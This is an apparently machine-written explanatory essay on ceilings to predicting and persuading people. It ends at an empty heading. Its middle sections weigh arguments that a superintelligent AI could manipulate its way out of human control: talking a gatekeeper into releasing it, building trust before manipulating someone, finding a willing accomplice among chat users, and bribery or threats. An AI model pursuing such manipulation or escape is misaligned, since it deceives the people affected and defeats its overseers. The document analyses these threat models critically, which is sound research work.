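# Limits on predicting and influencing human minds and societies

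## What it means for prediction or influence to have a ceiling

Physicians, lenders, generals, advertisers and election campaigns all try to predict what people will do, and often to change it. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have measured how well these efforts work. Writers disagree about how well a far more capable intelligence could do. Some expect it to model and steer people almost at will. Others expect it to do little better than the best humans already do, because of chance, people's reactions to predictions and their resistance to influence.

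The disagreement is about a ceiling, meaning the best performance any predictor or persuader could reach in a given setting, not the best anyone has reached so far. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) calls the upper limit on predictive accuracy "predictability" and argues that estimating it helps forecasters decide whether to look for better methods. The search is worthwhile if they are far below the limit but wasted effort if they are already close to it.

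The setting has to include the task, which could be predicting what one person will do, predicting what a crowd or an electorate will do, changing what people believe, or changing what they decide. Success at any one of these four tasks is weak evidence of success at the others, for reasons that depend on how predictions go wrong.

### Removable and irreducible error

Every prediction is based on an information set, which is everything the predictor may know when making it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain how this limits prediction using the example of "observationally identical" people, who are alike on everything in the information set. Suppose two children have the same answers to every question in a survey. A predictor using only the survey cannot tell them apart, so it must make the same forecast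 for both. If one later gets good grades and the other poor ones, the forecast is wrong for at least one of them, however good the predictor is. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome of all children with those answers.

This splits the error in two. Irreducible error is the spread of individuals around the average of their look-alikes. Learning error is the gap between the forecast and that average. Squared and averaged over a population, the two add up exactly:

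expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Better models and more cases reduce learning error, but only a change in the task, such as adding new kinds of information, reduces irreducible error. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed families whose data had been used in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which researchers used 12,942 survey variables, collected from birth to age nine, to predict outcomes at age fifteen. One girl, whom they call Bella, did much worse at school than her happy childhood suggested. Her father had died after the last of those surveys, and her mother had become depressed. No analysis of the earlier answers could have revealed his death. Other irreducible error in the contest came from facts that the surveys had omitted or measured too coarsely, and a different survey could have captured some of them.

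But adding questions also multiplies the possible patterns of answers. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no items, there would be more possible patterns than people who have ever lived, and the contestants predicting grades had 2,121 children to learn from. So "removable" does not mean removable by intelligence alone. A brilliant analyst with too few cases would still need knowledge from elsewhere.

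### Why a failed prediction does not prove a ceiling

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) argues against calling an outcome unpredictable because current attempts to predict it have failed. Prediction error can come from an imperfect model, poor measurement of the outcome, or missing or badly measured facts about the person. These errors are all "epistemic", meaning they result from a lack of knowledge and could in theory be removed. Any error left after that would be "aleatoric", or truly random. But nobody observes aleatoric error separately from epistemic error, and nobody knows what data will become collectable or how good algorithms will get. Error is therefore irreducible only relative to a particular set of information, and a failed prediction never proves by itself that a ceiling has been reached.

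Earlier work on machine learning had reached a similar view. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe two classes of data points that overlap on one measurement, so no method can sort them all, but separate cleanly when a second measurement is added. They also treat the coin flip, their standard example of pure chance, as random except to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows every force and position in nature.

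The kind of information can matter more than the amount. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a construction we can picture as two rooms and a hidden switch. In the first room, the switch has no effect, and tossed coins land heads half the time. In the second, every coin lands heads if the switch is on and tails if it is off. Someone who has watched only the first room can predict a toss in the second with no better than 50% accuracy, even after a million observations. Seeing a single toss in the second room would reveal whether the switch is on, and therefore how every other coin there will land. Similarly, even a large number of records of ordinary life may not help predict how people would behave in circumstances none of them has yet met.

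None of this shows that better data will help. Yan and Rahal accept that some outcomes may be strictly random, and that the random part depends on how far ahead one looks. For example, a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections later. Their stronger claim, that no one can know where the ceiling lies, goes too far when researchers understand the source of the chance. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy to estimate a ceiling for forecasts of who will have a child, and the best models fell short of it. That ceiling applies only to predictors that cannot observe the biology the simulation treats as chance.

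### A worked example

Researchers often score predictions by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. It compares the predictor's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the predictions ÷ variance of the outcome)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On new cases, a bad predictor can score below 0. Correlation, a looser measure, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If a predictor's forecasts match the true frequencies, R² is the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so a correlation of 0.5 means an R² of only 0.25.

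Suppose half the people in a population have a 90% chance of moving house within the year and the other half have a 10% chance. Half the population moves overall, so if moving counts as 1 and not moving as 0, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A forecaster who knows every person's exact chance and must answer yes or no should say yes for the first half and no for the second, and will be right 90% of the time. If the forecaster gives probabilities instead, the average squared error (known as the Brier score) will still equal the average of chance × (1 − chance), according to a formula for yes-or-no outcomes in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (Nakatani and Hashimoto, 2026). That is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both halves, so R² is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

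The predictor has made no mistake, and only new information about the people would improve its forecasts. Thinking longer would not help, and a predictor with a million times its intelligence and the same information would make exactly the same forecasts.

| What the predictor knows | Right yes-or-no answers | Average squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the event happens to half the population | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
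| A marker that puts people in the correct half 80% of the time | 74% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Each person's chance, 90% or 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Also a fact that splits the 90% group evenly into 100% and 80%, and the 10% group into 0% and 20% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Everything that settles the outcome, if anything does | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Nakatani and Hashimoto show that the pattern is general, in that extra information never increases the expected error of a predictor that makes the best use of what it knows. One measure can also change without the other, as in the fourth row, where R² rises but the share of right answers stays the same.

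### One person and many

In the same population, the collective outcome is easy to predict. Among 10,000 such people, the number who move house will be within about 60 of 5,000 95% of the time, even though one in ten forecasts about individuals is wrong. Lundberg and colleagues make the same point about social research, where group averages can be well known even though the people within each group vary widely.

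That calculation assumes that people act independently. Often they copy one another, and then the advantage can reverse. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, which *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) reviews, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join an activity before they do. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the next joins, and it spreads to all 100. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with a single rioter, though the average threshold would change by only one hundredth. A predictor who was right about 99 people's thresholds and off by one on the last could therefore expect 100 rioters when there would be only one.

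### Prediction and influence

Judging influence, unlike prediction, requires comparing what would happen if someone acted with what would happen if they did not. *Everything Is Prediction*, an account of machine learning as statistical inference, concedes that no degree of predictive accuracy is enough to make this comparison without further assumptions. Some facts predict an outcome very well because they are consequences of it. A person who has just bought a wedding ring will probably marry soon, but sending rings to single people would not cause them to marry.

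*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) examined a case where the difference mattered in practice. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 students at New York community colleges received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. About 43% of them filed by the deadline, compared with 37% of the other students, and the estimated effect was 6.4 percentage points. A percentage-point effect is the gap between a group exposed to persuasion and a control group, measured in the share who act or on a scale from 0 to 100. In relative terms, filing rose by about a sixth, so a report that just says "percent" can mislead. Researchers have to compare groups because they cannot observe what the same student would do both with and without reminders.

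Athey and colleagues estimated that reminders should go first to students with a middling chance of filing and last to those least likely to file. They estimated that reminding the least likely students first would do very poorly, so accurate predictions of behaviour were a poor guide to changing it. Influence can also succeed without individual prediction. The reminders raised the number of students who filed by about six in a hundred, although no one could identify which students had filed because of them. With enough control over people, prediction becomes trivial, as when a jailer predicts where the prisoners will sleep tonight.

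An AI's effect on people's attitudes can also be a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models talked with British adults about real petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The versions that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other. With so few conditions, the data cannot rule out a moderate link. But instructing the model to supply information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

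A ceiling on influence therefore needs its own definition. It depends on the means available (a text message, a long conversation, money, force), the time allowed and the starting point. If 37% of people already take the intended action, no method can raise that share by more than 63 percentage points.

### Where limits might come from

Chance is the most familiar possible cause of a ceiling. An outcome may depend on events that no information available beforehand would reveal, such as the death of Bella's father. Xu and colleagues add that tiny errors grow over time in chaotic systems, and that interactions between people can amplify or dampen a small stimulus.

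Reflexivity is the dependence of a social outcome on what people believe or are told about it. A published forecast can help bring about what it describes, or lead people to prevent it. *FuturICT* (2011), a proposal for large-scale computer modelling of society, suggests that suitable data might show in advance which of these effects, if any, a forecast will have, so reflexivity need not always prevent accurate prediction.

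Human resistance limits influence more directly than it limits prediction. People ignore messages, distrust the sender, argue back, or agree and then do nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants for their attention and found that the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This is consistent with resistance among the rest but does not prove it.

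### Present methods and any intelligence

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, ask whether predicting social outcomes is more like predicting the return of a comet or the roll of a die. Failure to predict a comet's return comes from poor data or a poor model, which enough effort can correct, whereas even a perfect forecast of a die roll is only a probability. Because poor predictions are consistent with either case, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that weak results in the Fragile Families Challenge do not show that lives are inherently unpredictable. It accepts the narrower conclusion that, with the data typically available, predictions of individual life outcomes will very likely be poor.

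*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) defends the stronger claim that people and social systems are unpredictable in principle. It draws on the philosopher Paul Cilliers, who held that complexity cannot be compressed, so no model simpler than the system can capture it fully. At most, this rules out a complete model. *Automating Ambiguity* grants that people have habits and fairly stable patterns of behaviour, and a partial model can exploit those. The dispute is about how well a partial model could predict or influence people.

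A limit that applies to every intelligence has to rest on what none could find out in time, whatever its methods. Chaos can provide such a limit. If errors in measuring a system double every week, measurements a thousand times finer extend useful forecasts by only about ten weeks, however intelligent the forecaster is. Most published scores for predicting people don't establish a limit of this kind, because they come from particular datasets and algorithms. A more capable intelligence might beat them by using the same information better or by obtaining information the researchers lacked. The predictor in the 90/10 example could improve only by obtaining more information.

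## The case that a superior intelligence could predict and steer people almost at will

Several writers on advanced AI expect it to learn far more about people than any researcher has and to use that knowledge in ways no human could. Most worry more about AI steering people than about it predicting them, because they fear an AI with its own goals that needs people's help to reach them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI outside human control would need people to act for it in the physical world until dexterous robots became common.

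Some of these writers claim only that an AI could persuade better than any human. Others claim that it could persuade almost anyone to believe or do anything. Both groups use the term "superhuman persuasion", but the second claim is much stronger. If the best human fundraiser gets money from 20 people in 100 and a machine gets it from 25, the machine is superhuman in the first sense, even though 75 people refused.

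### What its holders have written

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wanted. The others are strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization.

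Bostrom also considers an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and warns its users against asking too many questions or reading the answers in too much detail. *Book Review* (2026) quotes his warning that a socially manipulative AI of this strength might need to send only a few bits of information to "bend us to its will".

Much of this follows from the definition. An AI that was better at manipulation than all of civilization could presumably manipulate a few operators, so the open question is whether any AI could be that good. The remark about bits is bolder, if Bostrom meant it literally. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possible messages, and twenty bits one of about a million. For twenty bits to be enough, at least one of those million messages would have to work on the person reading it. That is believable if the operator is already wavering,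 but much less so if they have firmly decided to refuse.

In a few role-plays called the AI-box experiment, one person played an AI shut off from the world and another played the gatekeeper who could let it out. *An AI-in-a-box success model* notes that some gatekeepers did let it out, even though the "AI" was only a human. The players did not publish the conversations, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether it would have worked on someone with a real disaster to prevent. There were also too few games, all among people who chose to play, to give a useful estimate of how often gatekeepers would yield.

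Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI could end human life, told a TED audience that such an AI "could be super persuasive". He called the brain "a great place to exploit" because nobody understands exactly how it works (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something bad for them. The comparison conveys how large the gap might be, but adults often fail to talk a two-year-old into going to bed, and they get their way in the end partly because they are physically stronger.

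In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. He did not say in the post how far such an AI would surpass human persuaders, so the post is consistent with either claim.

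None of these remarks is a full argument. Five arguments can support them, and each needs a different premise.

### Combining every persuader's skill

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, came closest to making the case step by step. In *AI #92*, from November 2024, he starts with an AI that imitates the best human persuaders, whose success proves that such skill is possible. He then supposes that it also reads every signal from the listener correctly, has unlimited time to think, knows a great deal and makes no stupid or emotional mistakes. He says the result would be a "persuasion monster". He finds it absurd to think that humans are already near the limit of persuasive skill, though he admits that he convinced hardly anyone when he argued this at a conference.

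People differ in who can persuade them, which strengthens the first step. A preacher, a salesman and a politician each win over a minority, and not always the same one. A machine with all their skills could use whichever approach works on each person, and so might win over most people.

The gain from combining persuaders' skills depends on how much the groups they can persuade overlap. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 10% of a population to the same cause. If no two of them appeal to the same people, a machine that combined their skills could win over everybody. If each person's response to one persuader is independent of their response to the others, the machine could win over 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten appeal to the same easily persuaded tenth, the machine could still win over only 10%.

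The cause has to be the same for all ten. Perhaps everyone can be persuaded of something by someone, but a person who could be converted by a preacher and sold a car by a salesman may still refuse to give either of them a password. The skills also have to be ones a machine can copy. A veteran who persuades other veterans relies on having served, and an old friend relies on years of kept promises. And the machine has to find the right approach before the wrong ones put the listener off.

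If all of that holds, the machine beats any single human, possibly by a wide margin. But in the 65% case, none of the ten could move the other 35% of people, and combining the ten's skills does not by itself supply a method that works on them. To reach those people, the skills would have to reinforce one another, or the machine would need new ones.

### Practising on millions of people

Practice might produce new skills. Mowshowitz imagines the machine planning a conversation with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that helped programs master the board game Go. Before each move, the program plays out many possible continuations, tracks which ones end well, and picks the move with the best record. In a conversation, the moves would be things to say, and simulated humans would supply the replies.

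The simulated humans have to answer as the real one would. A Go program knows what every move does to the board because the game has exact rules, but a machine has no such rules for predicting a person's replies. If a simulation gets the substance of each reply right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get ten replies in a row right only about 35% of the time. The machine can reduce this problem by replanning after each real reply, so that it seldom relies on the tenth step of a forecast. Replanning doesn't correct errors that the simulation makes consistently, such as assuming that a polite listener is convinced.

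Practising on real people would avoid that problem, and there is money to pay for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that perhaps ten billion dollars a year is spent on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where advertisers can quickly see what works and adjust. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* expects large discoveries from this kind of work. It describes the brain as a "kludge of spaghetti code" running outside the environment it evolved for, and concludes that it must have what hackers call exploits, inputs that make a system do what it should not. Finding them would take sensors recording the behaviour of thousands or millions of people for several hours a day, and social media allows automated experiments on that scale. The experiments matter more than the recordings, because facts that predict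 behaviour well can be useless for changing it.

Optical illusions show that some exploits work on nearly all human brains, but their effects can be narrow. Making two equal lines look unequal does not give anyone control over what the viewer does with their savings. A software exploit works on every copy of a program, but each brain is also shaped by its own experience, so a trick that works on one person may fail on another.

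Practice also makes a machine better only at what it can measure. An advertiser learns within seconds whether someone clicked, but may need months or years to learn whether someone's politics or loyalties have changed. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says that AI can probably get better at persuasion through trial and error, but that the feedback loop seems "pretty long". People may also change in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that they might become more stubborn and sceptical once AI can argue for any view better than a human can.

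So the argument makes it likely that a machine could beat any human at getting clicks, sign-ups or small purchases, where each attempt soon gets a result. It gives little indication of how successful the machine could eventually become, because practice can stop helping. In noughts and crosses, a million practice games teach a player to avoid losing, but a million more will not help that player beat an opponent who also makes no mistakes.

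### Whether the best humans are near the limit

Evolution only had to make humans persuasive enough to get by among other humans, not nearly as persuasive as possible. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended a similar idea in an exchange with the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, which a reader quoted in a comment on *AI #92*.

nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" with all of humanity as its devotees. That would take a "super-cult" attractive even to people who would normally be very unlikely to join a cult. Alexander replied that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thinks that a scale stops at the most extreme case observed. Socrates, he wrote, might have supposed that nothing could be colder than about 40°F (4°C), because Athens rarely got colder than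 that. Scientists later established the true limit, absolute zero, through careful experiments and theory.

Alexander also argued that others had surpassed Hubbard. Hitler joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of Germany. Muhammad, a merchant, first converted his own family and had conquered Arabia by the time he died at 62. Alexander concluded that the level of ability to worry about is the one above Muhammad's.

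He is right about the burden of proof, at least against anyone who says the best human persuaders have already reached the limit. Every human persuader has had one body, one lifetime and a few hours a day to practise, so it would be a strange coincidence if any of them had become as persuasive as possible. But his analogy includes a limit. Although Socrates would have misjudged where it was, no refrigerator will ever cool anything below −273°C. A lack of evidence for a low limit on persuasion doesn't show that the limit is high.

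The historical examples are weaker than the analogy, because they mix persuasion with force and luck. Muhammad needed an army for his conquests. Alexander cites an estimate that 90% of Germans approved of Hitler even during the war, but they lived under a dictatorship that punished dissent and controlled the news. He anticipates the objection that Hitler exploited existing anger, and answers that there has been anger everywhere and only one Hitler. But the winner would also look unique if many agitators tried and luck decided which of them succeeded.

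Alexander's best reply to nostalgebraist is that some people who hated Hitler went to a speech out of curiosity and came away pledging their lives to the Nazis. A super-cult would need reluctant converts like these. But people who left unimpressed had no such story to tell, so we can't estimate from these stories what share of the sceptics converted.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that AI systems beat humans at Go with strategies that even the best players had not foreseen after centuries of serious play. Persuasion is surely more like Go than like noughts and crosses, which an ordinary adult already plays perfectly. But unlike a Go player, who has to answer each move under fixed rules, a listener can walk away, ask a friend or refuse to give a reason.

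Bostrom's broader reason to expect a large gap is that a fairly small gain in mental ability over other animals gave humans their power over the world. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that brains grew much more before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom says a superintelligence would be to us as a human is to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no corresponding power.

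The evolutionary argument is therefore fairly strong evidence that a superior intelligence could predict and steer people better than any human can. But because it gives no estimate of how far the best human performance falls short of the best possible, it does not show that such an intelligence would face almost no limit.

### Influence without argument

An AI could steer people by paying them, threatening them, lying to them, befriending them or controlling what they read. People who doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible often picture only a conversation in which the AI talks until the listener agrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI that builds a person's trust for some time before manipulating them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, thinks that some AIs may take on human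 traits to appeal to our compassion.

Access to many people would help with all of these. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that AI companies, through their chat services, have access to almost a billion people and to information about them that rivals what the NSA, the American electronic spying agency, has. An AI that needed only one accomplice could search all those users for the person most likely to agree.

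Such methods clearly work. Employers get millions of people to do dull jobs by paying them, and governments collect taxes from people who would rather keep the money. This kind of influence changes behavior more reliably than beliefs, and for many purposes changing behavior is enough.

The argument works only if the AI already has the money, the secrets or the trusted position, and no equally well-placed rival. A bribe of $10,000 buys the same things whether a genius or a fool offers it, though a genius may choose a better person to bribe. Someone else can offer more, or call the police. If one actor controlled nearly all the money, force and information in a society, it could steer almost anyone's actions, but so could a ruler of ordinary intelligence in the same position. The argument therefore reaches "almost no limit" only by assuming most of the power that persuasion was supposed to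 win. Bostrom would answer that the AI could get its resources through its other superpowers, by stealing money through hacking or earning it in business. The conclusion then depends on how good the AI is at hacking and business as well as on how well it understands people.

In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen he worries that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model learns from those conversations, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone, or the model itself, intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Even if Altman is right, an accidental shift in everyone's beliefs would be influence on an enormous scale but not control, because nobody would have chosen the direction.

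### Predicting a person from a model of the brain

The last argument starts from physics. What a person does next depends on the state of their brain and body and on what reaches their senses. A detailed enough model, given the same inputs, should therefore do what the person would do. The AI could then steer the person by trying a million messages on the model, resetting it each time, and sending the real person only the one that worked best. Such models would also provide the accurate simulated humans that Mowshowitz's tree search requires.

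To predict a person by modeling their brain, an AI would have to know the brain's state in enough detail, and nobody yet knows how much is enough. Yudkowsky remarks that we do not understand the brain, which means it may have weaknesses we don't know about, but also that we don't know what a model of it would have to include. Conversation alone would probably not supply the detail, since two people with different brains can type the same few thousand sentences to a chatbot. The model would also have to run faster than real time, or its forecasts would arrive too late.

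If the brain magnifies tiny disturbances, even an excellent copy will diverge from the original. The AI could run the copy many times with small variations to estimate the probability of each outcome, but some of its forecasts would still be wrong.

Even a perfect model of a person's brain would predict their next reply far better than their next ten years, because the coming decade depends on events outside their head. A perfect model of Bella's brain at age nine, in the Fragile Families study, would not have predicted her father's death.

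Perfect prediction would not guarantee control either. By searching a perfect model of a person, an AI could find the most effective message for them, but it could not do better than that with any other message. If the person would refuse after every one of the million messages, the AI learns only that it will fail. It could try a longer campaign, since a person's mind might change a good deal over months or years. But it would have to foresee or control what else happened to the person during that time, which takes power over their surroundings as well as knowledge of their brain.

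## The case for low ceilings, and for small advantages that are enough

Some people who doubt that an AI could steer humans at will think no intelligence could be much better than the best human forecasters and persuaders. Others accept that there is a limit, perhaps a low one, but don't expect it to protect anybody, because they think an AI only slightly better than its human rivals could still win the contests that matter.

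### Why nobody keeps winning

A strong chess player can beat weaker players again and again, anywhere. Sceptics of superhuman persuasion point out that nobody has a comparable record in politics. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, usually in the one country and decade that suited them. Lenin, for example, never had to rise from obscurity in a second country. The sceptics conclude that such people owed their success more to being right for their time and place than to an extraordinary gift for persuasion.

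They say much the same about persuasion on a smaller scale. Hypnotists succeed mostly with people who want to be hypnotised. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low level, finding the right customers and making many attempts matter more. Persuasion rewards skill less reliably than chess does because it is noisy and has no clear rules.

Luck alone would produce one-off winners. If 100,000 ambitious people each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over a country, about ten would succeed even if they were all equally talented. Each of those ten would have the same 1 in 10,000 chance of doing it again somewhere else, so we would not expect any repeat winners.

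But skill could leave the same record, because hardly anyone makes a second attempt. A successful dictator usually stays where he is, and few people could start a new political career in a foreign language. Napoleon took power twice, in 1799 and 1815, but both times in France and the second time with soldiers who had already served under him. To tell skill from luck, researchers would need persuaders who had made thousands of attempts in many settings, and there are none in national politics.

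Human persuaders in particular are also limited by being right for only one time and place. A politician has to give the same speech to a whole crowd, and what pleases one listener may annoy the next. An AI could talk to each voter alone for fifteen minutes and say things that voter already believes. A good politician could do that too, but not with forty million voters. The historical record is therefore fair evidence that one message rarely wins over a whole society, but much weaker evidence about what someone could achieve by approaching people one at a time.

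### How much more intelligence would help

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the distance between human performance and the best possible performance "headroom". She guesses that there is a lot of it in the areas that matter, but she considers this an open question and thinks the answer varies by task. A task can have little headroom because it is simple, like noughts and crosses, or because it is too complicated. For example, an AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic.

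Grace suggests that if human behaviour is like the weather in this respect, an AI might not be able to predict or manipulate it much better than people already can. Much better advertisements would soon meet "much better immune responses", and brilliant virtual prosecutors would face brilliant virtual defence lawyers. In such contests, an AI could beat any human and still gain no more than human winners did before.

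Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are more intelligent than average, but not dramatically. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty help people get their way, and an AI might have none of them. She imagines AIs that speak very persuasively but get little power, mainly because everyone knows they want it for pointless ends.

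Humans differ a good deal in ability, at least at chess, where Grace says the gap between the best and worst players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving pieces at random. She uses this to answer the objection that humans are too alike for comparisons between them to tell us anything about a much larger gap. But her earnings figures compare people who each have one body and one working day, so we can't infer from them what an intelligent system would gain from running a million copies of itself, or from starting with the trust of millions of users.

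### Are the best humans already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make testable predictions based on the low-ceiling view. They think that forecasting and persuasion both have high irreducible error and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They present these predictions as part of what they consider the median outcome, not as certainties. The AI Futures Project disputes them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

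Their doubts about prediction come partly from checking other people's reported successes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor's doctoral research led the two of them to major flaws in the methods behind models for predicting civil wars. These flaws remove some of the evidence that civil wars are predictable, but they do not show that a better model would fail.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, agrees that some error is irreducible but, like Scott Alexander, sees no reason to put the limit at the best human performance so far. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020.

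Records can keep being broken even when the limit is close. The men's 100 metres record has been broken many times since 1912 but has fallen by only about 10%. The AI Futures Project compares its opponents to someone who sees that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and decides that this must be the speed of light. Sprinters are close to a limit, but it is a limit of human legs and doesn't apply to cars.

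The dispute is over how much of the remaining forecasting error is irreducible. An AI can easily outperform human forecasters, who tire, forget things and can read only a few hundred pages a day, but it will fail as they do if nothing knowable in March determines who will win an election in November. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if most of the error is irreducible, and nobody has measured how much of it is.

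Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes a rough estimate of how far the best possible AI would beat the best human forecasters. It assumes a lead similar to three existing ones: prediction markets over simple statistical models, the best forecasting team over ordinary professional forecasters, and chess programs over grandmasters. If a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and the event was going to happen, that AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. The choice of comparisons is close to arbitrary, as the post more or less admits, and the conversions between scales are rough. Still, the range shows how both sides could be partly right, because an AI could outperform every human forecaster and remain unsure about most of the things people want to know.

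The prediction about forecasting already looks doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes developers who say their AI forecasters are beating prediction markets by wide margins, and its author believes them.

The prediction about persuasion is harder to judge. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarises four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems persuaded people by text more reliably than expert humans. The experts matched the AI only when the researchers artificially constrained it. That rules out a ceiling at the level of those experts, at least in text. But the conversations were about policy issues and donations to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor had limited their prediction to acts against self-interest. They had already discounted an earlier test in which people donated a £20 bonus, because people often give to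 charity anyway.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that chatbots have been linked to several suicides, and possibly to a man's attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The stakes of those acts were high, but they are a few cases among hundreds of millions of users, and they don't show how often a human with the same access to the same people would have had the same effect. The term "self-interest" also makes the prediction hard to refute. If someone gives away their savings after a month of conversations with an AI and says it was the best thing they ever did, Narayanan and Kapoor could say the prediction still holds.

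### Limits that come from society

Someone who could read every individual mind perfectly might still be unable to predict a society. The sociologist Duncan Watts co-wrote a paper with Martin, Hofman and others on whether social outcomes are more like a comet's return or a die roll. He has also run experiments with online music markets, where the same song could be a hit in one group of listeners and a flop in another. If early accidents decide which song or party gets ahead, even perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes won't identify the winner.

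People can sometimes steer events they can't predict. A thermostat keeps a house at 20°C, even though nobody can predict every draught, because it responds to each change in temperature after it happens. Similarly, a propagandist who doesn't know which of fifty rumours will spread can release them all and promote whichever one does best. This works only if there is time to react, so it is little use in a bank run that ends within hours. It also gets harder if a rival is promoting the opposite rumours.

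### The argument from evolution

For as long as humans have lived in groups, those who persuaded others well have got more allies, mates and food. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that evolution therefore optimised the human mind heavily for persuasion, but not for mathematics. On this view, AI should surpass humans at mathematics and programming long before it does at persuasion, and it may have little room to improve on the best human persuaders. The commenter was unsure, since language models already write good legal arguments and persuasive posts in online debates. Another reader replied that those settings reward research and orderly reasoning, and that Charles Manson built a cult without using either.

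The argument helps explain why machines surpassed people at arithmetic so early. Most people struggle to multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads but can see at a glance that a friend is annoyed, so a machine has less room to improve on human performance at the second task.

Long selection for an ability does not show that the ability can't be improved further. Natural selection has favoured fast cheetahs for a very long time, but an ordinary family car can outrun one on a motorway, because selection could only improve muscle and bone. Similarly, selection could not reward humans for holding a million private conversations at once, or for remembering every word each listener had ever said, because nobody could do either.

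Natural selection also acted on listeners, since people who believed whatever they heard would have lost out to liars. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans evolved to be wary of what others tell them. If persuasion and resistance improved together, the best human persuaders might be far from perfect and still find most people hard to persuade. Listeners' resistance would limit an AI as well, which makes it a better argument for a low ceiling than the claim that humans have perfected persuasion.

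It is uncertain how well human wariness would protect people from persuasion by AI, because that wariness evolved against human speakers. For example, if a stranger writes a patient 600-word answer to your question, the effort is a sign that they care. An AI can send such an answer to everybody with almost no effort, and readers may still trust it because it seems to show care.

### A slight advantage may be enough

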